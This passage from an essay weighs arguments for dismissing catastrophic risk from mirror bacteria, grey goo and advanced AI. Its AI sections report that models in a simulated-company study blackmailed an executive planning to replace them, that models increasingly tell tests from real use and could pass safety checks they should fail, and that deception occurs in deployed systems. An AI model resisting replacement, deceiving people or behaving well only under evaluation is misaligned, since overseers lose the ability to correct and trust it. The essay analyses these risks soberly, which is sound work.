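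Some specialists would wait to impose hard limits until researchers have assembled an ordinary cell from parts and it can reproduce itself. They reason that a mirror version would be much harder to make, so there would still be time to act. In July 2026 a team led by Kate Adamala, the first author of the *Science* warning, announced a synthetic cell that grows, copies its DNA and divides. Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* explains that the cell is not alive, because it needs constant supplies of food and ribosomes, the machinery that makes proteins. Researchers have therefore not reached the specialists' checkpoint, but they are clearly closer to it.

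Researchers at the policy institute RAND reject this approach. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, they see few reliable early warning signs and fear that containment may become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Waiting for the checkpoint passes the timing test only if countries can agree on a ban and enforce it before anyone gets from an ordinary cell to a mirror one. Nobody knows how long either would take, and setting rules in advance, as the UN board and others asked, avoids having to guess.

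### The checkpoints before extinction by AI

The best-developed argument that people would see an AI catastrophe coming also uses checkpoints. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accepted that extinction by a superintelligent AI was not impossible. They identified three ways one species has caused another's extinction in the past: competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, and changing its environment.

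None of these applied to AI as it stood. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent one would presumably want to preserve humanity. It could decide that people were unnecessary only after machines had taken over the whole supply chain, including mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Robotics was advancing much more slowly than software, and people could intervene at every major step towards such an economy. AI could not hunt us either, unless governments gave it control of weapons of mass destruction, which would be dangerous even with a stupid AI. It could harm the climate only if people kept building data centres for it.

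Richards and colleagues concluded that "we will know in advance" when the risk is becoming credible. They thought the risk should not be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though they did not want research on it to stop.

This argument is much better than the usual dismissal because it includes what has to stay the same and what would count as a change. Its physical claims have also held up. In late 2026, people still run the mines, power stations and chip factories, and no AI could keep itself going for long without them.

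The argument that an AI would not destroy the humans it depends on is weaker. People depend on fisheries and forests and have ruined many of both, usually without meaning to. Dependence on humans would restrain only an AI that planned well and cared about its own future, and it would not stop a person from using AI to make a germ. The list of past extinctions is also only a record of precedents, and a new kind of agent might cause extinction in a way that is not on it.

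Checkpoints can also pass quickly. Richards and colleagues argue that robotics will lag behind the digital world, where progress is fast because computing power grows exponentially and copying is nearly instantaneous. But that also means that if one AI system learned to do an engineer's work, a company could run thousands of copies within days, all working on robotics. Factories would still take time to build, so the physical checkpoints would remain, but slow progress in the past would be a poor guide to how long each one lasts.

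People may also pass a checkpoint without noticing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen. Companies, governments and media serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces that work one task at a time, each replacement may be a sensible decision on its own, and people could still lose their influence without any single event that looks like a takeover. This scenario is as speculative as the others, but it shows that the absence of an obvious milestone is weak evidence of safety.

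People can also notice a checkpoint and carry on. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The essay described this sort of expansion as a point of human control, and the plan's backers treated it as good news. The checkpoint on weapons has worked somewhat better. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

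Suppose an AI would have to pass three checkpoints, and people have a 70 percent chance of noticing each in time. If the chances are independent, the probability that all three go unnoticed is 2.7 percent. If a single cause, such as secrecy at one company, would hide all three, the probability is closer to 30 percent. Neither figure includes the chance that people notice and do nothing.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

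More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

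The first edition, from January 2025, mentioned ways to ease the dilemma, such as early-warning systems and rules that require particular precautions once certain evidence appears. These are also checkpoints, but the response is decided in advance, which addresses the problem of people who notice the evidence but carry on anyway. This helps less if the evidence is unreliable, and the 2026 edition reports that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. An AI that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass a safety check it should fail.

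The record of safe use cannot answer the question either. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by the one-in-ten standard, four years without a catastrophe rule out only a hazard rate above about 58 percent a year. The systems of 2022 were also much less capable than today's.

### Which claims about AI no longer hold

Between 2015 and 2023, people who said there was no mechanism for an AI catastrophe were usually thinking of a particular ability that AI lacked. Several of those abilities now exist. AI progress has not stayed as gradual as Shermer expected. In 2023, Russell listed long-term planning among the abilities that language models lacked, but the leading systems now manage long software tasks.

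Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI would have no urge to dominate or survive, because it did not evolve. They may be right about the urge, but AI can behave harmfully without one. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a simulated company. Models from every developer sometimes acted harmfully, for example by blackmailing an executive who planned to replace them. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. Milder deception has already appeared in widely used AI systems, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

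| Claim, 2015–2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI is narrow and its progress gradual | False of the leading systems |
| AI cannot carry out long tasks | False for many tasks on a computer |
| AI will not deceive or resist people unless somebody builds in human drives | False in tests, and deception also occurs in ordinary use |
| Developers will keep powerful AI away from the internet | False, since companies sell AI agents that browse, write code and send messages |
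| AI cannot help a novice make a biological weapon | No longer safe to assume |
| AI cannot maintain itself without people | Still true |

The row on weapons is based on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way. Failing to rule this out does not show that the models would give such help.

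In Sienicki and Sienicki's sequence, the steps from an AI system's first harm to extinction remain conjectural. Nobody has publicly shown that an AI system would pursue a harmful aim over months outside a test, or that it could keep running while its developers and governments tried to shut it down. Nor has anyone shown how it would kill or permanently disempower everyone, including people far from any computer. The 2026 report's experts found that AI systems had early signs of the abilities needed for a loss of control, but not at a level that would make it possible. They also found that specialists disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was.

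A sceptic can therefore still say that no complete mechanism is known. But the missing steps used to include abilities that researchers were trying to build, and they built several within a few years. Most of what is still missing concerns how AI systems will behave and how well people will respond, and nobody can predict either from a list of inventions.

### Comparing the three

| Question | Grey goo | Mirror bacteria | Advanced AI |
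|---|---|---|---|
| What is missing? | A workable design | The ability to make and assemble the parts | Evidence for the later steps |
| What must stay the same? | Missing parts and little motive | Technical difficulty, then restraint | Human control of the physical economy |
| Does nature or physics set a limit? | Yes, through energy and heat | None known that would make it safe | None known near human ability |
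| How much warning? | Probably years | Visible progress, then an unknown interval | Many signs, with no agreement on what they mean |

The case for dismissing a near-term risk is strongest for grey goo. That dismissal has a good record over both three and 20 years, several independent obstacles remain, and few people have a reason to remove them. The case would still be strong even if Smalley's argument were wrong.

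This argument is very strong against a risk from mirror bacteria in the next few years, but weak after about 2034. The people who know most about the obstacles to making these bacteria expect those obstacles to be overcome, and disagree mainly about what would happen afterwards. A sceptic can dismiss the hazard over 20 years only if Ellington is right about the biology or the restrictions hold.

The claim that AI is far from having dangerous abilities has lost most of its support. The remaining argument is that the later steps toward catastrophe will fail or that people will stop them, and nobody has a measurement that could settle it. That argument could still justify a low estimate of the risk, but it differs from the one Shermer made in 2017.

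One of these hazards could also hasten another. The estimate that mirror bacteria are at least a decade away assumes a certain pace of research. According to The Straits Times, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that an AI more capable than any available in early 2026 could shorten that time considerably. Relying on the estimate therefore also means relying on a forecast of AI progress.
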